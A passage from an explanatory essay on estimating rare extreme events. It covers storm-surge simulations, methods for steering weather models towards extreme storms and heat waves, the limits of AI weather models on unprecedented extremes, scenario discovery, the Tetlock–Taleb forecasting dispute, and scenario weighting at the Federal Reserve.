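Tampa's worst simulated storm follows a path similar to that of the 1921 hurricane but has stronger winds, and it produces a surge of 5.9 metres. The same model gives 4.0 metres for the 1921 storm, slightly more than the 3.3 to 3.8 metres that people appear to have observed. A rise of 6 metres would flood much of the land around Tampa Bay.

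For Cairns, in north-eastern Australia, the physical method gives a much higher estimate than extrapolation. An earlier study extrapolated from the record of past storms and put the 10,000-year water level at 2.6 metres, including the tide. Lin and Emanuel's estimate is more than twice as high, even without the tide. Geological traces of ancient floods in the region also indicate higher levels than the historical record does, which is good evidence that extrapolation missed the worst storms.

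Dubai is the most surprising case. Most of its simulated storms form inside the Persian Gulf, where the surface water can reach 32 to 35 °C in summer. The Gulf is also too shallow for a storm to stir up much of the cold water that would normally weaken it. Dry air and wind shear usually prevent storms from forming there, but when both are briefly favourable, a storm could become extremely strong. The worst simulated storm has winds of 115 metres per second, compared with 87 for Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, the strongest cyclone then on record, and raises the sea at Dubai by about 7.5 metres. The second-worst surge, of more than 5.5 metres, comes from a storm with winds of only 65 metres per second but a particularly bad combination of path and size. Surges as extreme as these two have return periods of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 years.

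The result for Dubai is also the hardest to check. Lin and Emanuel could test their surge model against measurements from real storms at Tampa and Cairns, but the Gulf has no recorded storms to use. They repeated the Dubai calculation with a more detailed reanalysis and got similar surges, so the coarse climate data probably didn't cause the result. However, both calculations used the same storm model and would share any error in it.

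The probabilities are uncertain for the other cities too. Lin and Emanuel gave every storm in a region the same average outer size, although real storms vary and larger ones push up more water. When they let the size vary for Tampa, the return period of a surge like the one in 1921 fell from between 100 and 300 years to as little as 60. Their published confidence intervals leave out this variation in size because they reflect only the number of simulated storms. Their figure of 1 in 10,000 is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

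If 100 coastal cities each independently faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a surge every year, the chance that at least one would be hit within 30 years would be about 26 percent, even though the risk to any single city may look too small to plan for.

Warming makes these surges more likely. Lin and Emanuel used six climate models to study Tampa under a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions. A surge that had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year in the late twentieth century has a yearly chance of between 1 in 3,100 and 1 in 1,100 in the middle of this century, and between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 700 towards its end. Over 30 years, the chance rises from 0.3 percent in the late twentieth century to between 1.2 and 4.2 percent in the late twenty-first. In one model, a storm late in this century runs parallel to the Florida coast, turns sharply towards Tampa and causes a surge of 11.1 metres.

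The risk increases in all six models, but for different reasons. In one, the number of storms near Tampa more than triples. In three others, it grows by less than 25 percent, so most of the added risk comes from stronger storms.

### Turning a real hurricane into a worse one

Simulating storms at random wastes most of the effort on harmless ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search for an extreme storm directly. They take a real hurricane and look for small changes to the weather a few days earlier that would have sent the storm on a far worse course.

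The researchers' main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and struck Nova Scotia. They wanted to make the simulated storm behave like Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and hit the East Coast of the United States. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a component trained on past weather. They could use it to calculate how a slight change to each starting value, such as the temperature at one point, would affect the forecast two days later.

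Hakim and Agrawal give each forecast a score, called the loss, which in simplified form is

J = (forecast − target)² + a · (changes to the starting weather)² + b · (jump in the first hour)²

The first term is large when the pressure near Sandy's landfall point is far from a very low target. The second penalises large changes to the real weather of 22 September. The third penalises abrupt changes at the start of the forecast, which are a sign of unrealistic noise. Using gradient descent, the computer then shifts all the starting values slightly in the direction that reduces J, reruns the forecast and repeats this 1,000 times. The first 100 to 200 rounds moved the storm from Nova Scotia to the American coast, and the later ones made it stronger.

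The final storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa), compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for Sandy; lower pressure means a stronger storm. Most of the effect came from changes to the atmosphere around the hurricane, where a trough, or dip, in the jet stream shifted slightly west and merged with the storm. When Hakim and Agrawal altered only the surroundings, they got a storm of 954 hPa on a Sandy-like path, but altering only the hurricane mostly delayed its move north. The method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes, producing pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

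The strength of the final storm depends on how heavily the loss penalises changes to the starting weather. With a penalty five times as large, Fiona reached about 940 hPa, and with no penalty it reached 896 hPa. The choice of penalty is arbitrary, so the method can't show how bad such a storm could plausibly become.

The model's grid cells are also roughly 300 kilometres wide, far too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. It gave Fiona a pressure of 985 to 990 hPa for most of the forecast, while the real storm's was 930 to 935. The real Fiona was already deeper than Sandy, and the altered storm is worse mainly because of where it goes. Reassuringly, more detailed versions of NeuralGCM produced nearly the same path, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa, but they don't properly resolve the core either.

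Hakim and Agrawal stress that their method gives no probability. To illustrate how unusual the altered Fiona is, they made 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, about as large as those found by gradient descent, and none produced a similar storm. If such changes produced a Sandy-like storm 3 times in 1,000, there would have been a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The true share is therefore probably below 0.3 percent, but it could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Even an exact figure would apply only to that day's weather and wouldn't give the chance of such a storm in a given year.

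Hakim and Agrawal also compared the altered weather with balloon measurements. At one point the air in the trough was −22 °C, while the record low for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, is −21 °C in data going back to 1963. The storm therefore needs a trough near the limit of what has been observed at that time of year. They suggest estimating the storm's probability by working out how often such a trough and a hurricane occur together.

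Research on AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, gives another reason for caution. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that this rapid growth is missing from AI models trained on the usual coarse data. A search for small changes with large consequences could therefore give wrong results in such a model. NeuralGCM still solves some physical equations, so the finding may not apply to it. Even so, repeating the altered forecasts in a conventional high-resolution model would be a valuable test, which Hakim and Agrawal also recommend.

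### Keeping track of the probability

Researchers can search for extremes and still calculate their probability. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues did this in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (2025) for week-long heat waves in France and the American Midwest. They ran 400 copies of a summer in a simplified climate model. At regular intervals, a fast AI model forecast which copies were heading towards extreme heat, and the procedure duplicated those and stopped many of the others.

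The probabilities stay correct because each copy carries a weight. Suppose the procedure keeps the hottest tenth of the simulations at each of three stages and makes ten copies of each one it keeps. Each copy then counts for a tenth of its parent, so a simulation at the end counts for 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one thousandth, of an ordinary one. The real procedure chooses copies more flexibly but weights them on the same principle.

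Lancelin and colleagues checked the results against 50,000 ordinary simulated summers. With 400 copies, their method accurately estimated heat waves with return periods of up to 50,000 years, whereas 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about 50 years. Fitting a statistical curve to 400 summers gave ranges that included the right answer but were up to four times wider. When the AI model alone generated 50,000 summers, the estimates were wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade.

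This is strong evidence that the method efficiently finds the extremes of a given climate model. As Lancelin and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the model's extremes are accurate.

### AI weather models and unfamiliar extremes

AI weather models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional ones. If they could produce realistic storms stronger than any in their training data, they would be able to generate grey swans with little computing. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained a model called FourCastNet after removing every moment between 1979 and 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This took out roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the training data. They then had the model forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018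 to 2023.

The version trained without strong storms consistently failed to forecast Category 5 storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts by versions trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa, the threshold Sun and colleagues used for Category 5. Forecasts by the version trained without them stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When started from a storm that was already very strong, this version forecast that the storm would weaken. Another version, trained with a random quarter of the data removed but the strong storms included, did well, so the smaller amount of data wasn't the cause. All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, so the usual accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem.

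However, when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast some Category 5 storms there. It had apparently learned from similar storms elsewhere.

This may explain an apparent forecasting success in Dubai. In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell there in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead and gave useful warnings up to eight days ahead. A third, FuXi, forecast only about 25 millimetres at five days. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was also quite accurate.

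Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, investigated why the AI models had succeeded. They found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They then trained GraphCast further on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never had more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 millimetres, although it still got the winds and pressure patterns right. This is convincing evidence that GraphCast had relied on storms in other places. Because the rain was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the world, the case is weak evidence of how well AI models would forecast events that would be new everywhere.

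AI models can also underestimate extremes that do appear in their training data. Sun and colleagues looked at the five heaviest comparable rainstorms in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023, each of which dropped 90 to 100 millimetres in 12 hours. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 millimetres five days ahead, although its training data included a similar storm that dropped 126 millimetres. This is partly because AI models tend to blur small, intense features.

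Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared models on a much larger set of events. For 2020 alone, they collected 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They counted records separately for each place and calendar month, so a single heat wave could produce many. Most AI models did better than ECMWF's physics-based model across all weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate for records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if each forecast were loosely capped near the local maximum in the training data.

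Testing models only on events that turned out to be extreme can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better.

Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, which should reduce the blurring. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, Google DeepMind's FGN, forecast storm position better than ECMWF's physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But FGN and GenCast, another of the three, still underestimated the strongest winds. The results are good evidence of progress on hurricanes in general, but they don't show that the models can forecast storms stronger than any they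 trained on, because the paper didn't test such storms separately.

Weak winds seem to be an avoidable flaw. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also trains on a database of past cyclones, and reports that it forecasts intensity better than specialised physical models. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use it. But learning more from past storms may not help with a storm unlike any of them. Rare storm paths can pose the same difficulty. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather forecast typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

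*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and concludes that physics-based models still have the advantage for record-breaking events. However, only a handful of the studies dealt with records, and almost all of those tested the older type of AI model. For now, AI seems most useful for grey swans when it directs a physical model towards extremes, as in the heat wave study, and least trustworthy when it generates the extremes itself.

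### Near misses that could have been worse

Analysts outside meteorology can also alter a real event until it becomes a disaster. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, calls the result a downward counterfactual. After an accident, people usually ask how it could have been avoided, which psychologists call upward counterfactual thinking. Woo recommends also asking how it could have been worse, and asking the same about near misses, which people tend to forget because they did little harm.

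Hakim and Agrawal's version of Fiona is a downward counterfactual, although they don't use the term. Lin and Emanuel mention another. Their worst storm for Cairns resembles Cyclone Yasi, which narrowly missed the city in 2011, but has winds about 10 metres per second stronger and a path about 160 kilometres further north.

An example from a human system is the cyberattack that cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Engineers restored power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. In a downward counterfactual, the attackers would also have disabled manual switching, and the power might have stayed off for days or weeks.

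Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than disasters. Suppose that an airport has five near-collisions a year and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a crash. The expected rate is then

5 × 1/1,000 = 1 crash in 200 years

The airport could make this estimate even if it had never had a crash. The weak point is the 1 in 1,000 figure, which someone has to estimate from the details of each incident, such as how the distance between the aircraft varied. If near misses lead the airport to change its procedures, the old rate may no longer apply.

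A downward counterfactual is also easier to take seriously than an invented disaster, because much of it has already happened. But starting from past events limits what people will find. Before 2015, planners who reviewed only earlier power cuts might have considered storms and broken equipment but not hackers.

### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

Scenario discovery starts from a plan instead of a past event. Researchers at RAND developed it as part of robust decision making, an approach that looks for plans that work acceptably in many futures rather than the plan that works best in the most likely one. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, and mark the ones in which it fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of those futures, such as "demand grows by more than 2 percent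 a year and rainfall drops by more than 10 percent".

Analysts judge such a description by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that fit the description, and density is the share of the futures fitting the description that are failures. Suppose that a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and that 150 futures fit the description, of which 120 are failures. Then

coverage = 120 / 200 = 60%

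density = 120 / 150 = 80%

A broader description usually has higher coverage but lower density, so analysts have to choose a compromise that decision-makers can understand and use.

In 2013 David Groves and colleagues at RAND published a study of this kind on the Colorado River, which supplies water to seven American states and Mexico. They tested the existing rules for managing the river in thousands of futures with different river flows, water demand and operating rules. One failure they looked for was Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. In July 2022 it fell to about 1,040 feet. Such an analysis can show, for example, that the lake is in danger when a low long-term average flow coincides with a severe drought of several years.

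In intuitive logics, participants choose the most important uncertainties before they write any stories. In scenario discovery, a computer first tests the plan against a wide range of values, and the important uncertainties are the ones that make it fail. If the mortgage bank had included large falls in house prices in such a model, its directors would probably have found that their plans depended on house prices. A reverse stress test does something similar with a single equation. Planners can also use the conditions under which a plan fails as signposts, for example by watching the average flow of the Colorado.

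The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on the range of futures analysts choose, so it is not a probability, although it can look like one. Suppose a plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10 percent. If analysts spread their futures evenly between a 20 percent fall and a 20 percent rise, the plan fails in 25 percent of them. Widening the range to 40 percent in each direction raises that share to 37.5 percent, even though the plan and the climate are the same. The method also can't reveal a danger that nobody put into the model.

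### Where no physics constrains the model

These methods depend on a model that still works in extreme conditions. The laws of motion and heat apply to a storm with winds of 80 metres per second as well as to a breeze, although modellers have to simplify them. There are no comparable laws for borrowers or voters, so a model of their behaviour may fail in a crisis. People who usually repay their loans may stop when their neighbours stop too, and a government may suddenly change the rules.

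Epidemics fall somewhere in between. In a standard simple model, the share z of a population that eventually catches a disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R · z)

where R is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. When R is 1.5, about 58 percent of people catch the disease. When R is 1.2, about 31 percent do. Biology sets limits on R, and z can't be more than 100 percent, but people can move R from 1.5 to 1.2 by staying at home a little more. A modeller can therefore calculate the consequences of each value of R much more reliably than the value that people's behaviour will produce.

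Human systems also have hard limits and known connections that a model can use. A plane crash can't kill more passengers than the plane can seat, and a reservoir can't supply water it doesn't have. Banks' accounts show which of them would lose money if another failed. Modellers can therefore often calculate the damage from an event in a human system even when they can't calculate its probability. For example, a map of an electricity network shows who would lose power if particular substations failed, but not whether anyone will attack them.

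Lin and Emanuel could scatter weak storms over the ocean because a storm's path doesn't depend on what people have protected. An attacker chooses targets and may avoid the substations that engineers have just protected, so a simulation that picks substations at random can underestimate the harm from a well-informed attack. Past attacks are also a poor guide to the next one once both sides have learned from them.

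Models of financial crises are also harder to test. Lin and Emanuel could compare their model with the hurricane of 1921, and weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day. A model of a financial crisis can be checked against only a few past crises, each of which took place under different rules. Running it a million times shows very precisely what its assumptions imply, but adds no evidence that they are right. Taleb makes a similar objection to curves fitted to ordinary events.

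For human systems, the most reliable results are therefore conditional, such as how much a given attack would cost or how low a river must fall before a plan fails. An electricity company deciding how much to spend protecting its substations would still want to know how likely an attack is, and it has to rely largely on human judgement to estimate that.

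## The forecasters' view: put probabilities on rare events and keep score

People can test their judgement about wars or attacks by stating it as a probability and checking it against what happens. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has tested political forecasts this way since the 1980s. He and his colleagues think planners should put probabilities even on unlikely events, because planners learn little from scenarios without probabilities.

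### Why a bare scenario can't be wrong

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) discusses four RAND scenarios for China's place in the world in 2050. China dominates the world in one, leads Asia and some other regions in another, stagnates in the third and falls into a deep crisis in the last. The scenarios cover nearly everything from rise to decline, so one of them will look roughly right whatever happens, and nobody can learn from the outcome whether the planners understood China well.

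Vague warnings have the same fault. Someone who says a war "could well happen" can claim foresight if it does and point to the word "could" if it doesn't. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore want questions that pass a "clairvoyance test", meaning a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they mean. For example, "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague.

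A government that can't afford to prepare for all four scenarios for China needs some idea of which are more likely, even though scenario planners don't intend them as forecasts.

Forecasters usually keep score with the Brier score. If f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

(f − x)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average score is

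p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from chance. The second part is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe.

Tetlock's best-known results come from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran in the early 2010s. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how his team, the Good Judgment Project, won it, partly by grouping its most accurate participants into teams of "superforecasters". Over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

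This is strong evidence that people can get better at forecasting political events over short periods. But the organisers chose questions about events they thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening, which leaves out most grey swans. Scoblic and Tetlock admit that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing when they look three to five years ahead.

### The dispute with Taleb

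In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) applied the distinction between simple and complex decisions, from Taleb's four quadrants, to forecasting. They called yes-or-no predictions "binary" and open-ended gains and losses "vanilla", and warned that using binary bets to protect against vanilla losses can be disastrous.

Taleb (2019) developed the objection alone in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. In his example, a trader expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. This can be consistent. If the market has a 70 percent chance of rising by 1 percent and a 30 percent chance of falling by 10 percent, it will probably rise, but its average change is a fall of 2.3 percent.

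In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade", and the dispute became heated. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the mathematics. The average loss from events larger than a threshold K, counting smaller events as zero, is

K · P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

A yes-or-no forecast gives only P(X > K), the probability of passing the threshold. The integral adds the harm beyond the threshold. Under a power law, it equals the first term divided by α − 1.

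Suppose forecasters correctly put the chance of an epidemic that kills more than a million people next year at 2 percent. The first term is 20,000 deaths. If α is 3, the integral adds 10,000, for an average of 30,000 deaths. If α is 1.1, it adds 200,000, for an average of 220,000. The forecasters would give the same answer and earn the same score in both cases, although expected deaths are about seven times as high in the second.

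Taleb and colleagues also show that a small error in an event's probability can produce a large error in its estimated size. Suppose planners prepare for an epidemic of a size that has a 1 in 100 chance of being exceeded each year, but all their probabilities are wrong by a factor of two. The size they prepare for will be wrong by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is about 1.26 if α is 3, but about 3 if α is 0.62, Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics.

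In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that superforecasting was never meant to estimate the tails of distributions. They argue that better probabilities and greater awareness of systemic risk support each other, using signal detection theory, which compares correct alarms with false ones. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch 84 percent of real threats also raise the alarm for 50 percent of harmless ones. For ordinary forecasters who catch as many real threats, the false alarm rate is 67 percent. Forecasting research can reduce false alarms, and Taleb's warnings can persuade governments to tolerate more of them.

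The argument is sound, but the expected benefit is smaller for rare events. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 possible threats are real. At those rates, superforecasters and ordinary forecasters would each catch about eight of them. Superforecasters would raise 495 false alarms, compared with about 663 from ordinary forecasters, but fewer than 2 percent of the superforecasters' alarms would be real. The rates also come from questions about much more likely events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that nobody had tested superforecasters on extreme risks, and that the benefit of their methods probably falls towards zero as events become rarer.

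Their other argument is harder for Taleb to answer. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous, and calls for precaution only against risks that are fat-tailed and can multiply through a whole system. But people have claimed that genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, pose such risks. Anyone who dismisses one of these claims while acting on another has judged how probable they are, even without stating a probability.

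The two sides also disagree about whether better probabilities would change any decision. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to raise the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 percent. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 to 10 percent.

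Both examples are fair, because the value of a better estimate depends on the decision. If a stock of medical equipment costs $2 billion and would prevent $50 billion in losses during a pandemic, it is worth buying when the chance of a pandemic is above 4 percent. Raising the estimate from 1 to 10 percent changes that decision, but raising it from 15 to 17 percent doesn't.

Tetlock and Taleb disagree even about what their joint paper said. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers write that it treated the two approaches as complementary, while Taleb insists it said the opposite for fat-tailed quantities. The abstract gives Taleb some support, since it dwells on the danger of confusing the two kinds of prediction, but that warning doesn't rule out using both.

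Forecasters can meet much of Taleb's objection by asking about several thresholds, such as the chance that an epidemic kills more than 1 million, 10 million or 100 million people. The answers, called exceedance probabilities, together describe both how likely the danger is and how large it could be. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that work on extreme risks needs whole distributions like this. But forecasters get almost no feedback on the highest thresholds, which matter most in a fat-tailed distribution.

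### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores a set of forecasts that ran long enough to include some rare changes. People made them in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these periods ended in 2022.

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers compared specialists, defined as people who had worked on the subject, with highly educated people who hadn't.

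The table gives the average Brier scores. The benchmark forecast assigns every case a probability equal to how often such changes actually occurred. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear status: specialists** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Nuclear status: non-specialists** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
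| **Nuclear status: benchmark** | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders: specialists** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| **Borders: non-specialists** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| **Borders: benchmark** | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better than the non-specialists. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72 percent to changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for non-specialists. Greater alarm alone doesn't explain the difference, because when specialists put a chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference, though both groups beat the benchmark.

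One forecaster explained in 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The exceptions were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

These results show that people can sometimes foresee a rare change decades ahead when it has visible causes, such as a weapons programme and a hostile neighbour. But the evidence is thin. All the nuclear changes came from those three countries, and they were counted as ten positive outcomes out of 126 because periods overlapped and questions were repeated. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and only 15 of the participants were nuclear specialists.

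The probability scale was also too coarse for grey swans. Participants had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and round anything below 5 percent to zero. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero, and the study can't distinguish people who thought an event had a 4 percent chance from those who thought it impossible.

Participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists put it at 5 percent over 10 years and the others at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score on the question would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

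The peaceful outcome doesn't show who was right. Even if the risk had been 5 percent every year, the world would have had a 28 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for such dangers. A forecaster who gives an event a probability f receives a penalty of −ln(f) if it happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, so the penalty for an event that happens grows without limit as f approaches zero.

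### How many questions it takes

Scoring can separate good forecasters from slightly worse ones only after a very large number of rare-event questions. The statistician David Aldous has studied how well tournaments identify the best forecasters, and the same algebra applies to rare events.

Suppose that many independent events each have a true chance of 3 percent. One forecaster always says 3 percent and another always says 1 percent. When an event happens, the first scores 0.9409 and the second 0.9801, so the first gains 0.0392. When it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.0009 and the second 0.0001, so the first loses 0.0008. The average advantage of the better forecaster is

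0.03 × 0.0392 − 0.97 × 0.0008 = 0.0004 per question

The advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.0068. After n questions, the standard error of its average is 0.0068/√n. For the expected advantage to equal two standard errors,

0.0004 = 2 × 0.0068/√n

which gives an n of roughly 1,200. At 20 questions a year, this would take about 60 years. The worse forecaster would still come out ahead about 2 percent of the time. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because they would all be answering the same questions, and events with a common cause count for less than independent ones.

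In general, if p is the true chance and q is the worse forecaster's estimate, the number of questions needed is about

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / (p − q)²

About 100 questions are enough to tell the better forecaster from the worse when the true chance is 60 percent and the worse forecaster says 40 percent, which is why ordinary tournaments work. It takes about 12,000 when the true chance is 0.3 percent and the worse forecaster says 0.1 percent. Logarithmic scoring helps a little, reducing the 1,200 questions in the original example to about 840.

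Large exaggerations are much easier to detect. If someone keeps giving a 20 percent chance to events whose true chance is 3 percent, a few dozen questions will usually expose the error. Keeping score can therefore discipline people who constantly predict disaster, but it can't show within a working lifetime which of two careful experts is better at judging a particular kind of rare event.

### Chains of shorter-term questions

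Scoblic and Tetlock suggest a way around this difficulty. Planners first write scenarios and choose signposts for each one. They then turn the signposts into precise questions with near deadlines. Forecasters give each question a probability and update it as news arrives. Planners can then see which scenario the forecasts are moving towards, often before any of the signposted events has happened.

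For the scenario in which China dominates the world, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. They also proposed asking whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its state television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. If forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that China would control the island from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would want to know, whether or not the larger scenario came about.

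A little arithmetic shows how an answer should change planners' views. Suppose that a scenario has a 10 percent chance, and that a signpost has a 40 percent chance of appearing if the scenario is under way but only 10 percent if it isn't. If the signpost appears, the chance of the scenario rises to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 31%

If the signpost doesn't appear, the chance falls to about 7 percent. The appearance of three such signposts would raise the chance to 88 percent if they were otherwise independent, but would raise it much less if they had a common cause, such as an economic boom. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend a varied set of questions partly for this reason.

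The choice of signposts matters. Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5 percent in 2023. Neither result is strong evidence about 2050, because Taiwan losing the island and China growing faster would both have been unlikely even if China were on its way to dominating the world.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a simplified version of the idea on its forecasting platform, Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* describes measurement as the main difficulty. Nobody can score a forecast of "U.S.-China tensions", so the organisers have to choose measurable quantities to stand in for them.

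Forecasters can build a track record on the short questions, but not on the link between those questions and the scenario. In the example above, someone still has to supply the 40 and 10 percent, and a scenario for 2050 will have only one outcome to check them against. The method also helps little with dangers that give no early signs, such as large earthquakes.

### Weighting scenarios to fit a distribution

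Central banks have a different version of the problem. Since the mid-1990s, staff at the Federal Reserve have shown its policymakers scenarios such as a credit crunch, without saying how likely they are. They have also used forecasts that give the probability of each rate of economic growth, without saying what might cause it. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, connect the two with a method called Scenario Synthesis, which they first set out in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025). It works as follows:

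1. Analysts express the main forecast, or baseline, and each scenario as a probability distribution, for example of economic growth over the next year. If a scenario gives only a single figure, they centre the baseline's distribution on that figure.
2. They choose a reference distribution that is meant to cover all possible outcomes. It can come from a statistical model, a survey or expert judgement.
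3. They mix the baseline and the scenarios, giving each a weight. The weights add up to 1.
4. A computer finds the weights that bring the mixture as close as possible to the reference.
5. The analysts look at where the mixture still doesn't fit, and write new scenarios to fill the gaps.

If p_j(y) is the distribution for scenario j and w_j is its weight, the mixture is

f(y) = Σ w_j · p_j(y)

and the computer looks for the weights that give a high value of

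∫ f(y) · p(y) / [f(y) + p(y)] dy

where p(y) is the reference. This measure reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions are identical. Adrian and colleagues add a small term that keeps any weight from falling to zero, and they don't allow a scenario to outweigh the baseline.

They tried the method on the Federal Reserve's scenarios from December 2007, the month the American recession began. The baseline had the economy growing by 1.3 percent in 2008, and the worst scenario, "Credit Crunch", had it shrinking by 0.4 percent. One reference, from the New York Fed, whose staff supervised the largest banks and dealt with financial markets every day, implied a 25 percent chance that the economy would shrink. The other, from a survey of professional forecasters, implied a 7 percent chance.

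The credit crunch scenario received a weight of 0.24 with the New York Fed's reference and 0.01 with the survey. Neither mixture fitted its reference well, because the scenarios weren't bad enough for the New York Fed's distribution or good enough for the survey's. The economy actually shrank by about 2.5 percent over the four quarters of 2008, so even the worst scenario was far too mild. Staff running the method with the New York Fed's figures would have seen that the set of scenarios needed a more severe recession.

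Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights are usually not probabilities, so 0.24 does not necessarily mean a 24 percent chance of a credit crunch. The weights are probabilities only if all the distributions come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. The baseline and two optimistic scenarios also received exactly 0.24, which suggests that the rule against giving any scenario more weight than the baseline affected the result.

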